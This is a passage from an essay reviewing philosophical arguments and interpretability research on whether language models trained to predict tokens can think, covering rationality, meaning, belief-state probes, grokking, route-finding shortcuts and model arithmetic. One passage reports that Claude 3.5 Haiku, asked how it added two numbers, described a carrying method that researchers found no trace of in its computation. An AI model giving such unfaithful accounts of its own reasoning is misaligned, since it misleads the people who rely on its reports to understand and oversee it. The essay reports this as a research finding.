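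Guaranteed consistency is too strict a requirement for reasoning. Højer takes the idea of invariance from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed that people violate it. In their 1981 study, 72% of one group chose a health programme that was certain to save 200 of 600 people over a gamble with the same average result. Only 22% of another group chose the same programme when told that 400 people would die. The participants reasoned badly, but few would say that they were not reasoning. Højer is right that prediction training does not guarantee consistency, and his two measures would be useful for comparing models. He also fairly complains that researchers came to apply "reasoning" to text laid out in steps without first showing that a logical process had produced it.

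### Missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a speaker's intentions are necessary to give words their meaning on a particular occasion, and that language models lack the right kind of intentions. They conclude that the models' outputs are literally meaningless.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to mean that, yet most people would judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention fixed the meaning, even against the obvious interpretation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, since any mark could have meant something else. The intention need not be conscious or explicit, as long as a thought containing Sita's concept of the animal caused her to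 say "bat".

Their reasons for denying such intentions to language models vary in quality. One is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text concerns caves or cricket. This is true of the vector that enters the first layer, but Millière and Buckner explain that later layers revise each token's vector based on the surrounding text, so the two uses soon have different vectors. Another reason is that a transformer, the usual design for language models, can process protein sequences or brain scans just as well, and has no mechanism for detecting that its numbers stand for words. They also argue that, since developers train a model to predict tokens from start to finish, any beliefs it has would be about statistical relations between tokens, and any intention it has would be to predict the next one.

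Some philosophers reply that a speaker can inherit a word's meaning from the people who already use it. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen describe Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano, but when she repeats the claim she still says something false about Peano, because she picked up the name from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a language model does the same, because its training text consists of words with a history of meaningful use. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer, drawing on the philosopher Saul Kripke, that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to talk about the emperor.

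Near the end of the paper they offer a stronger argument. Imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same grammar as English but completely different meanings, and suppose that its texts have exactly the same statistics as ours. A network trained on those texts would plausibly end up with the same weights and give the same outputs, so nothing in the network responds to what the words mean. But keeping the statistics the same would require reinterpreting the whole vocabulary. If only "cat" and "dog" swapped meanings, honest writers would stop writing "dogs bark", so "bark" would have to change its meaning too, and so on through the other words. Such a reinterpretation is possible in principle, but philosophers have long known that one could reinterpret the states of a person's brain in the same way. On most accounts, this is ruled out for people because some of their states depend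 on actual cats and dogs. The argument is therefore a version of the octopus argument, since it too depends on whether the system has contact with the world.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the outputs of language models have only what they call *ersatz meaning*. If an ant's trail happens to spell out a sentence, a passer-by can read it as if someone had written it, and ersatz meaning is what the passer-by gets from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn things from chatbots, and they think treating the outputs as meaningful is often a good way to acquire true beliefs.

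Even if they are right, their conclusion is about words, and a creature could think without saying anything meaningful. They come closer to denying thought when they say that a model's beliefs, if it has any, would be about tokens. But a belief about tokens is still about something, even if the subject is very odd, so a system that moved from beliefs about some tokens to a justified expectation about the next would meet the modest definition of thinking.

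### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang address thinking directly, and their argument has only two premises:

- If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
- If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
- Therefore ChatGPT does not think.

This form of argument is valid. If supposing that ChatGPT thinks leads to a contradiction, then it does not think, and anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject a premise. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reject the claim that a thinking ChatGPT would have to be rational. They define an inference as a move from one or more premise beliefs to a conclusion belief, and count it as correct if the premises entail or confirm the conclusion. A thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct.

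The argument that ChatGPT would not be rational depends on the difference between using a word and mentioning it. "Paris has two million inhabitants" uses the name to talk about a city, while "'Paris' has five letters" only mentions it. According to Stoljar and Zhang, ChatGPT's evidence consists of facts about words, such as how often "Paris" follows "the capital of France is". If it concluded from this that Paris is the capital of France, it would be drawing a conclusion about a city from premises about words, and they think such premises neither entail nor confirm the conclusion. If all its inferences are like this, every one of them is mistaken, even when the conclusion is true.

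Facts about words may not be such poor evidence. Most people outside France believe that Paris is its capital because of what others have said or written. If many generally reliable people write the same thing about a city, that is good evidence about the city. But the inference is reasonable because a reader treats the sentences as reports about something. Stoljar and Zhang could reply that a network trained to predict tokens does nothing equivalent. Whether it does depends on what is inside the trained network, and cannot be settled by facts about its training data alone.

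ChatGPT's conclusions might also be about words. From the frequencies in its training text, it might correctly infer only that "Paris" is the likely next token. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, Stoljar and Zhang grant this possibility but think it does little to support the claim that ChatGPT thinks, since ChatGPT would at best be making correct inferences about tokens. But a system that makes mostly correct inferences about tokens is rational by their definition, so if ChatGPT does this, the premise that it would not be rational is false. The argument would then show only that ChatGPT does not think about Paris, which leaves open whether it thinks about anything else.

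The remaining premise is that a thinker has to be rational. This idea has a long history in philosophy. Donald Davidson, for example, held that we cannot attribute beliefs to someone unless we can see most of those beliefs as reasonable. Stoljar and Zhang do not treat the premise as true by definition, and they allow for the many mistakes that psychologists have documented in human reasoning. They ask us to imagine a supposed thinker that never responds correctly to its evidence, and say it would be better to conclude that it is not a thinker. But this example is too extreme to establish their premise. They define a rational thinker as one that gets most inferences right, and the imagined one gets none right. A being that got one in three right would not meet their definition, yet the example gives us no reason to deny that it thinks.

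Gottlieb and colleagues go further and deny that even the extreme case supports the premise. They argue that anything irrational makes incorrect inferences, that incorrect inferences are inferences, and that making inferences is thinking, so anything irrational thinks. The second step is the most open to challenge, because adjectives don't always work that way (a toy gun is not a gun). They reply that a maths teacher who marks a bad inference in a pupil's work concludes that the pupil inferred badly, not that the pupil made no inference.

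They also find that very different theories of inference agree on this point:

- Paul Boghossian holds that to infer is to take one's premises to support one's conclusion. People can do that mistakenly, just as someone who sees a straight stick as bent is still seeing the stick.
- Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum hold that a transition is an inference if it follows a formal rule built into the mind, and the rule may be a bad one. A mind could have a built-in rule that goes from "if it rained, the grass is wet" and "the grass is wet" to "it rained", which is a fallacy.
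- Cameron Buckner counts some judgments of similarity as inferences. A lioness who has learned that giraffes are easy prey when stuck in a sandy riverbed may misjudge the depth of the sand and get kicked in the head, but she has still made a judgment.

These examples show that a single bad inference is still an inference. Stoljar and Zhang can accept that and still doubt whether there could be a thinker whose inferences were all bad. An illegal move can occur in a game of chess, but if every move on both sides is illegal, the players are probably not playing chess. The built-in fallacy is the best answer to this doubt. A mind that always followed that fallacious rule would go wrong systematically, in a way that depended on the structure of its beliefs, and saying that it was only calculating seems strained. On balance, the premise that thinkers must be rational looks too strong. That leaves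 Stoljar and Zhang with a narrower argument, that a network whose states are only about tokens does not think about the world. To support it, they would have to show what a trained network's states are about.

### Thinking by association

A rock is neither rational nor irrational, because it makes no inferences. Gottlieb and colleagues call such things *arational*, and suggest that a mind could be arational too if its thoughts followed one another by association alone. Thinking of Paris may bring France to mind because the two have often occurred together, with no rule or reason involved. Someone who has been sick after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, may feel ill at the smell of it even after learning that the cause was poison on that one plate. The new information is a good reason not to feel ill, but the association does not respond to reasons.

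They claim that language models, if they think at all, probably think only in this way. They leave open whether the models have mental states. A network of weighted connections could in principle carry out rule-governed inference at a higher level, so the claim does not follow simply from how neural networks are built. Their evidence is that developers change what a trained model does by repeated exposure or by reward and penalty, which alter associations in animals, and never, they argue, by giving it a reason.

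Users often give chatbots reasons and the answers change, which seems to be a counterexample. A model can also learn from examples in the prompt. Given that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, it can work out that 4 goes with 9, apparently by finding the rule "double it and add one". Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this does not look much like associative learning. But they argue that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, which do not change during a conversation, so the model cannot come to believe what the user has told it or act on it as a reason.

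This reply assumes that beliefs have to be stored in lasting memory. Some people with severe amnesia form almost no lasting memories but can follow a conversation. If you tell one of them that the shop closes at five and it is now six, they can conclude that the shop is shut, even though they will have forgotten the exchange by the evening. It would be strange to deny that they reasoned from what you said. A language model's activity during a conversation may be similar. If so, the claim that its thinking is purely associative is wrong about the occasions when it seems to reason best.

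Gottlieb and colleagues count association as thinking, because people say "that made me think of lawyers" when one idea merely brings another to mind. On the modest definition, association is a borderline case, and Hobbes would have called it prudence rather than reason. A purely associative mind would have states that are about something, but it would go from thinking of Paris to thinking of France because the two had occurred together, not because one thought supported the other.

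## Does a simple training objective limit what a network learns to do?

The argument that prediction yields only calculation depends on the further premise that training never gives a network more than accurate prediction requires. People often assume something like this when they call a language model "just a next-token predictor". Their opponents reply that the phrase describes a training objective, and that a network can meet a simple objective through a complicated process.

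### "Just a next-token predictor"

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, use the name "Justaism" for claims that a language model is "just a" predictor. They object that people who make such claims rarely name the capacity they think a predictor lacks. They exempt Searle, and Bender and Koller, who do name one. Their objection therefore applies only to claims that name no missing capacity, and it does not answer Bender and Koller's octopus argument.

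Millière and Buckner use the name *redescription fallacy* for the reasoning behind the slogan, which is that pre-training minimises prediction error, so the model only predicts tokens and therefore cannot reason. They object that this ignores post-training, which is a fair point about current chatbots but doesn't help establish what prediction alone can produce. Their second objection, which matters more here, is that a system's training objective does not completely describe what the system does. Their earlier *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) used the name more widely, to include dismissals of language models as mere statistics or linear algebra, so it would also cover the "it's just maths" argument. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) describe the "Just an X" fallacy and also defend the much stronger claim that models like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires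 and intentions. Showing that an argument against thinking is fallacious does not establish that claim.

Even if training on next tokens explains what a model writes, it may still be right to say that the model reasons. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that the training explanation makes an explanation in terms of reasoning unnecessary only if the two compete and the one without mental terms is better. Often they do not compete. For example, a full account of the nerve signals that moved someone's arm does not refute the claim that she reached for the glass because she was thirsty.

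Grzankowski and colleagues also point out that next-token prediction on broad data involves many different tasks. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, and predicting what follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic problem. The training objective therefore includes problems that reasoning would help solve, and nothing in it prevents a network from learning to reason to solve them. These examples don't show that any network does reason, because they are so familiar that a network could have memorised the answers.

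Where the explanations do compete, we should judge them by their predictions as well as their simplicity. "It predicts tokens" fits every possible output, so we can't use it to work out which problems a model will get right. The hypothesis that a model can keep track of what other people believe is riskier, because it predicts that the model will succeed on many new stories about mistaken beliefs, and this counts in its favour only if the model does succeed.

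Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the economical explanation may be right in one case. The training text is full of people describing their conscious experiences, which plausibly explains why a model can produce such descriptions without having any experiences. Reasoning seems different, because copying old sums is not enough to get a new sum right, whereas a copied description of toothache is as convincing as an original one.

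### The comparison with evolution

Hussain and colleagues suggest, as a joke, that by the critics' logic humans are "just next-child producers". Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet this simple criterion has produced animals that do mathematics. Keller and Eisenmann use the same comparison, noting that staying alive and reproducing have led animals to defend territory and form social bonds. Defending territory and forming bonds are *instrumental* goals, meaning they help achieve another goal. Hussain and colleagues think a network could acquire something similar during training. People usually write for a purpose, so a network that represents the writer's purpose may predict the next sentence better.

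In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander adds that the criterion that shaped a system need not appear in its thoughts. Evolution shaped human brains for reproduction, but a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy. Alexander argues that a network predicting the answer to a sum likewise need not think anything like "which token usually comes next?".

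Alexander admits that comparing evolution to next-token prediction mixes up two levels. Evolution designed the brain's ways of learning, so its counterpart is the AI company, which designs a network and its training to make a profit. The counterpart of next-token prediction is the learning a brain does during its lifetime. On one prominent theory, that learning also consists largely of prediction, in this case of upcoming sensory input. He thinks this second comparison is the accurate one and keeps the first because it is easier to explain. But the second depends on that theory of the brain, which is disputed, while nobody in this debate disputes evolution.

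Hussain and colleagues also note that our ancestors' environment may have been richer than a collection of online text, and that animals compete for resources. Both differences could have favoured goals that lead to cognition more reliably than prediction does.

Another difficulty with the comparison is that evolution has mostly produced organisms that do not think. The same selection for leaving descendants that produced mathematicians also produced bacteria and mosses, which are very good at it. Evolution refutes the general rule that simple objectives produce only simple systems, but it gives no reason to expect thought from any particular objective. A critic can drop the general rule and still claim that minimising prediction error on this kind of data does not produce thinking. Answering that claim requires examining prediction itself.

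### What good prediction requires

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on a podcast in 2023 that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued in interviews that predicting the next word really well requires understanding what came before it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) quote Sutskever's remark and call the intuition natural but not formal, although it can be made exact with a small example.

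Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin is fair and the other lands heads 90% of the time. A forecaster sees the results but doesn't know which coin was picked. Before the first toss, the best forecast for the probability of heads is 0.7, the average of 0.5 and 0.9. The biased coin is 1.8 times as likely as the fair one to land heads (0.9 divided by 0.5), so each head multiplies the odds that the biased coin was picked by 1.8. Each tail multiplies those odds by 0.2 (0.1 divided by 0.5).

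| Tosses so far | Probability that the coin is biased | Best forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Heads | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Heads, heads | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Heads, heads, heads | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Heads, heads, heads, tails | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The 84% forecast after three heads is an average of the two coins' chances of heads, 90% and 50%, weighted by how likely each coin is to be the one being tossed. Reaching it seems to require weighing two hypotheses about something the forecaster cannot see. A forecaster who always said 70% would have an average loss of 0.49 at this point, while the lowest possible is 0.44. Training therefore pushes a network towards the forecasts that weighing the hypotheses would give.

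The network could make these forecasts without weighing anything, by storing the right forecast for every possible history in a table. For 20 tosses, the table needs 2^20 = 1,048,576 entries. But the order of the tosses makes no difference to the odds, so a network that counted heads would need only 21 values, from 0 to 20. The table and the count give the same forecasts and therefore the same loss, so we cannot tell from low loss alone which one a network uses.

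Two practical facts favour the count over the table. First, networks have limited capacity, and for language the table would be impossibly large, as Højer's argument showed. Second, training covers only some of the cases. A network that sees 10,000 sequences of 20 tosses sees fewer than 1% of the possible histories. The count works for all of them, while a table would be blank for those missing from training.

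But these facts do not guarantee that a network will find the correct rule. It might learn a rough one that looks only at the last three tosses and forecasts 0.84 whenever all three are heads. This usually works quite well, but after five tails and then three heads, the coin is almost certainly fair and the best forecast is 0.50. Only about one sequence in 500 begins like that, so this mistake adds very little to the average loss.

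Sutskever's claim is true in a weak sense, because the best possible predictor must distinguish any two histories with different likely continuations, and what is likely often depends on facts outside the text. The claim is false if it means that a good predictor must use some particular process, because the table would also predict perfectly. It also concerns optimal or nearly optimal prediction, and actual networks may fall short in ways that barely affect the average loss.

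### Beliefs about a hidden process

Shai and colleagues tested whether trained networks make the distinctions that the best predictor needs. They used data from *hidden Markov models*, which are simple machines with a few hidden states. At each step, the machine emits a token and moves to a state according to fixed probabilities. An observer who sees only the tokens can predict them best by keeping a probability for each hidden state. Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities a *belief state*, a technical term that leaves open whether a network believes anything.

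When a new token arrives, the observer updates the belief state by this rule:

η′ = ηT / (total of ηT)

Here η is the old belief state, η′ is the new one, and T is a grid that gives, for each pair of states, the probability of emitting that token and moving from the first state to the second. In the coin example, the hidden states are "fair" and "biased", and the coin never changes. The belief state starts at (0.5, 0.5). After a head, multiplying each part by its coin's chance of heads gives (0.25, 0.45). Dividing by the total, 0.70, gives (0.36, 0.64), as in the table.

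In the machines that Shai and colleagues studied, the hidden state keeps changing, so an observer who knows exactly how the machine works still has to find out where it is. Their introductory example is a machine that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Consider three observers:

- One has seen nothing yet. The next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, because the machine could be at any point in the cycle.
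- One has seen 0 and then 1. Only one point in the cycle fits, so this observer knows that the random digit is next, and again the chances are equal.
- One has seen 1 and then 0. Either the 0 was the random digit and another 0 is next, or the 1 was the random digit and a 1 is next. The chances are equal once more.

All three observers should give the same forecast for the next digit but different forecasts for the digits after it. The observer who has seen 0 and then 1, for instance, knows that the digit after next will be 0. A predictor that kept only its next-digit forecast would lose this information.

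In the main experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from a machine with three hidden states and three tokens. The network saw only the tokens. A belief state here consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible histories form an intricate fractal. The researchers fitted a linear formula that converts the network's *residual stream*, the list of 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to, into three probabilities. When they plotted the results, the fractal appeared.

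A flexible enough formula might produce a fractal from almost anything, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the formula on 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states so that each was paired with the wrong history, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

Another of their machines emits two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. As in the earlier example of two coins followed by "same" or "different", no two of the digits correlate in the strict sense. The machine has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next digit. The network represented these states differently, whereas a network that tracked only next-digit forecasts should represent them alike. Shai and colleagues measured the distance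 between each pair of belief states inside the network. These distances closely matched those between the ideal belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), and matched the differences in next-digit forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31).

The network was trained only to predict the next token, yet it kept information about tokens further ahead. Shai and colleagues explain that two histories may differ in a way that doesn't affect the next token but does affect a later one. A network that discarded this difference would predict the later token less accurately. Training on next-token prediction can therefore lead a network to keep information about more than the next token, at least for a network that gets close to the lowest possible loss.

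The experiments were very small, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, while language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. A complete belief state for natural language would also need more numbers than a residual stream contains, so a language model could represent one only in compressed form, and nobody knows what the compression would leave out. The researchers found information about the belief states in the network but did not test whether the network uses it to update its forecasts.

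Rick Goldstein built a transformer by choosing the weights himself. It perfectly predicts the output of the machine that compares two digits, but its belief states do not have the simple linear layout found in the trained network. The two transformers make the same predictions in different ways, as the table and the count do. Optimal prediction therefore does not require the linear layout, so we learn something about training from the fact that gradient descent produced it.

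### When training finds a shortcut

Gradient descent can also miss a solution that the network could easily represent. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) begins with a common defence of next-token predictors. The probabilities of single tokens multiply to give the probability of a whole text, so a next-token predictor could in principle produce any kind of text, including text that takes careful planning.

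Bachmann and Nagarajan ask whether training a network to predict the next token produces an accurate predictor in the first place. They think this problem is deeper than the usual objection, which is that small errors add up. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a passage of 200 tokens has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error. That objection assumes the network has learned to predict each token accurately and makes errors only when it generates text, in which case another program might catch the errors and backtrack.

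They tested this with a route-finding task. Each graph has a starting point in the middle and several separate arms leading outwards. The network gets a list of the links in random order, along with the start and the goal, and has to write out the route. A small example, with two arms, looks like this:

- Links: 29→44, 50→12, 83→6, 50→71, 12→83, 71→29
- Start: 50
- Goal: 44
- Correct route: 50, 71, 29, 44

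The only difficult step is the choice between 12 and 71. Someone working forwards has to follow the arms to their ends to see which one reaches 44. Working backwards is much easier, because only one link leads to each of 44, 29 and 71.

During training, the network receives the correct route so far and predicts the next point. Once it has received 71, it can find the link that starts with 71 and copy the other end, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to unintended cues from its trainer.

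The network quickly learns to use the shortcut to predict every point on the route except the first after the start. Those later points then produce almost no error, so the network learns nothing more from them about the route as a whole. The first point is very hard to learn in isolation, because the network gets it right only if it carries out every step of the backward search correctly. If each of five steps had ten candidate operations, there would be 100,000 combinations, and getting four steps right would usually be no better than getting none right. Gradient descent works by making small improvements, and hardly any are available here. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a network on the first point alone, its accuracy stayed at the level of guessing.

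Each network trained on 200,000 example graphs and was tested on new graphs of the same shape. The table shows the percentage of complete routes that GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, got right on graphs with short arms.

| Method | Two arms | Five arms | Ten arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an arm at random | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Usual training | 48.9% | 19.4% | 10.3% |
| Training on reversed routes | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
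| Training without the route so far | 99.9% | 99.0% | 97.8% |

With the usual training, the model fitted its training examples perfectly but could only guess which arm to take on a new graph. When the researchers placed it on a random arm, it followed that arm to the end almost every time, whether or not the goal was there. Both a small transformer and Mamba, which has a different design, failed in the same way.

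Averaging accuracy over tokens would make this failure look mild. On the five-armed graphs, a route has four points after the start. A network that uses the shortcut always gets three of them right if it is given the correct route so far. It guesses the other, which is the only one that needs a plan, and is right one time in five. It therefore gets 80% of tokens right but only 20% of routes.

For the reversed routes, the network had to write the goal first and work back to the start, which made the next point easy to find at every step. The loss was still the ordinary next-token loss, and only the order of the text had changed. The usual failure therefore shows that prediction may fail to teach a plan when the text gives the plan's result before the steps that lead to it, not that a network trained by prediction cannot learn to find a route.

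The other fix changed the objective by replacing the route so far with meaningless filler, so the network had to work out every point from the list of links. It learned the points nearest the goal first, which suggests it had found the backward solution. But the fix worked reliably only for GPT-2 Large, and even that model failed when the graph had 20 arms or arms about 20 points long.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens with stories. A novelist who writes a twist has to know the explanation before writing the scenes that prepare for it, while a network can predict the explanation from the scenes it has already been given. They did not test this idea about stories, and they also offer no formal proof, did not try very large models, and say it is unclear whether the problem affects ordinary text. Keller and Eisenmann cite one contrary finding, that a Claude model picks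 out possible rhymes before it starts writing a line of verse.

The kind of data may matter as much as the order. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, argues that prediction works so well on text because language leaves out most of the detail we don't care about. *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, roughly the same as 30 seconds of very low-quality video. He noted that systems trained to predict video were far worse than language models at general reasoning. In a May 2026 revision, he says that newer video-trained systems deserve discussion but would not change his basic argument. If he is right, much of what a language model can do comes from people having already sorted the world into words, which is close to Smith's point about registering. We would also need to know what a network has to predict before judging what prediction can produce.

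### Representing, learning and thinking

A network may be able to represent a solution that training doesn't find. Goldstein's transformer shows that suitable weights exist for one task, but the route-finding experiments show that gradient descent can miss weights that work. Defenders of prediction sometimes overlook this and infer what a network has learned from what it could represent. Critics sometimes take one failure of training as proof that no predictor could do better, which the reversed routes refute.

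Finding the right rule through training doesn't settle whether following it is thinking. Three people could forecast the coin in different ways and always give the same number. The first looks up each history in a book with a million entries. The second counts the heads and reads the forecast off a card with 21 lines. The third considers which coin it is likely to be and works out the forecast from that. On the modest definition, the third is thinking about the coin and the first is not, although finding the page takes some thought. The second is a borderline case, because the count carries information about which coin it is, but nothing in the method depends on there being two coins.

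If someone announced that the coin had just been swapped for a fair one, the third person would immediately forecast 0.5, while the other two would have no entry for the news. A language model, unlike a network trained only on tosses, could receive this announcement, and its answer would be some evidence of which person it resembles. We could test this more directly by finding where the network represents the probability that the coin is the biased one, changing that probability, and seeing whether the forecast changes to match.

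## What has been found inside networks trained to predict?

A computer running a network can record every unit's output and can change any output partway through. Neuroscientists have nothing comparable for people. As Keller and Eisenmann point out, a typical brain scan averages over hundreds of thousands of nerve cells in each block of tissue. The hard part with networks is interpretation, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore mostly look for patterns across many units.

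### Reading a network and editing it

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's internal activity. Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model distinguishes true sentences from false ones. They run the model on many sentences of both kinds and record the activity *h*, a list of numbers, at one layer. They then look for weights *w* and a constant *c* that make this score positive for the true sentences and negative for the false ones:

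score = w · h + c

Finally, researchers test the probe on sentences it has not seen. Keller and Eisenmann describe one such probe, built by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, that was right 94% of the time using the twelfth layer of Meta's Llama-3-8B. They conclude that a model sometimes determines the truth in its earlier layers but still gives a wrong answer.

A probe on its own is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the network may not use the information that the probe detects. In a network that sorts film reviews into good and bad, the vectors for long words may differ slightly from those for short words. A probe could then detect word length, even though length does not affect the verdict. A flexible probe may also compute something that the network does not. If a network merely passes on the results of two coin tosses, a probe with three units can compare them and report "same"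 or "different". A single weighted sum cannot do that, as the four conditions for the coins showed, so researchers tend to trust simple probes more. They also try the same kind of probe on an untrained network for comparison.

To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers edit the activity and let the network continue from there. This is a *causal intervention*, and in its simplest form it adds a direction *v* with some strength α:

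new activity = h + αv

If *v* marks the difference between true and false, the edit should change the model's answer to the one it would give if the sentence were false. Any other change is less informative, since a big enough edit will disrupt any network. If the output stays the same, the network may still be using the information, because it may hold a second copy.

One proposed condition for a state to be about something is that it carries information and helps to cause behaviour. A probe can provide evidence that the state carries information, but only an intervention can test whether it helps to cause behaviour.

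### Addition on a circle

The most complete account of a trained network concerns a very small one. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 60 + 70 gives 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary label, so nothing in the input indicated that 6 comes after 5.

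The network soon got every training sum right but still failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call a late jump of this kind *grokking*. From the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out that the trained network adds in these steps:

1. It turns each number into an angle. For a number *a*, it computes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and *k* is a whole number. With k = 1, the number 60 becomes about 191° and 70 becomes about 223°.
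2. It adds the angles, using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a matching one for the sine. The total here is 414°, which is the same direction as 54°, so there is no need to subtract 113.
3. It scores every possible answer *c* by cos(w(a + b − c)). This is highest, at 1, when *c* is the right answer. In the example that is 17, whose angle is 54°.
4. It repeats this for several values of *k* and adds up the scores. With k = 1 alone, the wrong answer 18 would score 0.998, almost as much as 17. The network used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these count equally, 17 scores 5 in total and 18 scores about −2.

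A formula built from those five values of *k* accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When the researchers removed the five frequencies from the network's activity, its performance fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, it improved slightly.

The network's only task was prediction, but its training also applied weight decay, which keeps shrinking all the weights a little. Without this or a similar pressure, the network did not grok. With it, the network first memorised the training sums, then gradually built the circular method alongside the memorised answers. The jump in accuracy came while weight decay was removing those answers. In terms of the earlier coin example, the network needed something besides prediction error to move from the table to the rule.

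The result has held up in other settings, though the details vary. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism for the same sums. Simple one-layer networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, or 56 for this clock. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a model that gives its answers as images. Diffusion models learn to turn noise into pictures, so the method does not depend on next-token prediction.

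Like a pocket calculator, this network fails the test of generality, because it can do only these sums, and nothing in it resembles checking an answer for a reason. It does somewhat better on content, because nobody designed the circles to stand for numbers. The network learned them from sums over meaningless labels, and their structure mirrors that of the arithmetic.

### How language models add

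*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports that several language models add with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each favour some answers. A unit might respond when one of the numbers falls in a certain range, or when the result has a certain ending. One unit in layer 30, for example, most strongly promotes the answers "5", "005" and "05", and the paper classes it partly as a detector of results between 4 and 6. No single unit works out the sum, but their combined effect usually favours the right answer most. One of the models, Pythia, was trained only to predict the next token, so prediction was enough to produce this way of adding. The rules do more than store a list of sums, but they are not a general method because nothing guarantees that they cover every case.

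Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of parts of the model out of 30 million *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced which features fed into which on a given prompt, then tested the resulting hypothesis by editing the real model. They say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes.

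Given 36 + 59, the model works along two paths at once. One estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives something near 92. The other finds only the last digit, using a feature that acts like an entry in an addition table, where 6 plus 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. Its reply described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. The researchers found no sign of this method in the model's activity. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned separately how to do them. A model's account of its reasoning is therefore poor evidence of how it reached an answer.

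The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in texts that contain no written sums. One was a list of references with an article from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model was predicting the year of publication, 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, where the journal's numbering would put volume 0. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. Another text was a table of astronomical observations, in which the model was predicting the minute at which a 39-minute measurement would end. The model can pick out the numbers to add from a bibliography, whereas a pocket calculator needs somebody to enter them, and this counts in favour of generality. But Claude 3.5 Haiku had post-training as well as pre-training, so the result cannot be credited to prediction alone.

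### A board game from a list of moves

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player may place a disc only where it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so one move can alter many squares. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer only to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. It never received a board or the rules.

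After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move about once in 10,000 times. Memorised games do not explain this, because when the researchers left every game that began with one of the four possible first moves out of the training data, the network did nearly as well on games that began with that move.

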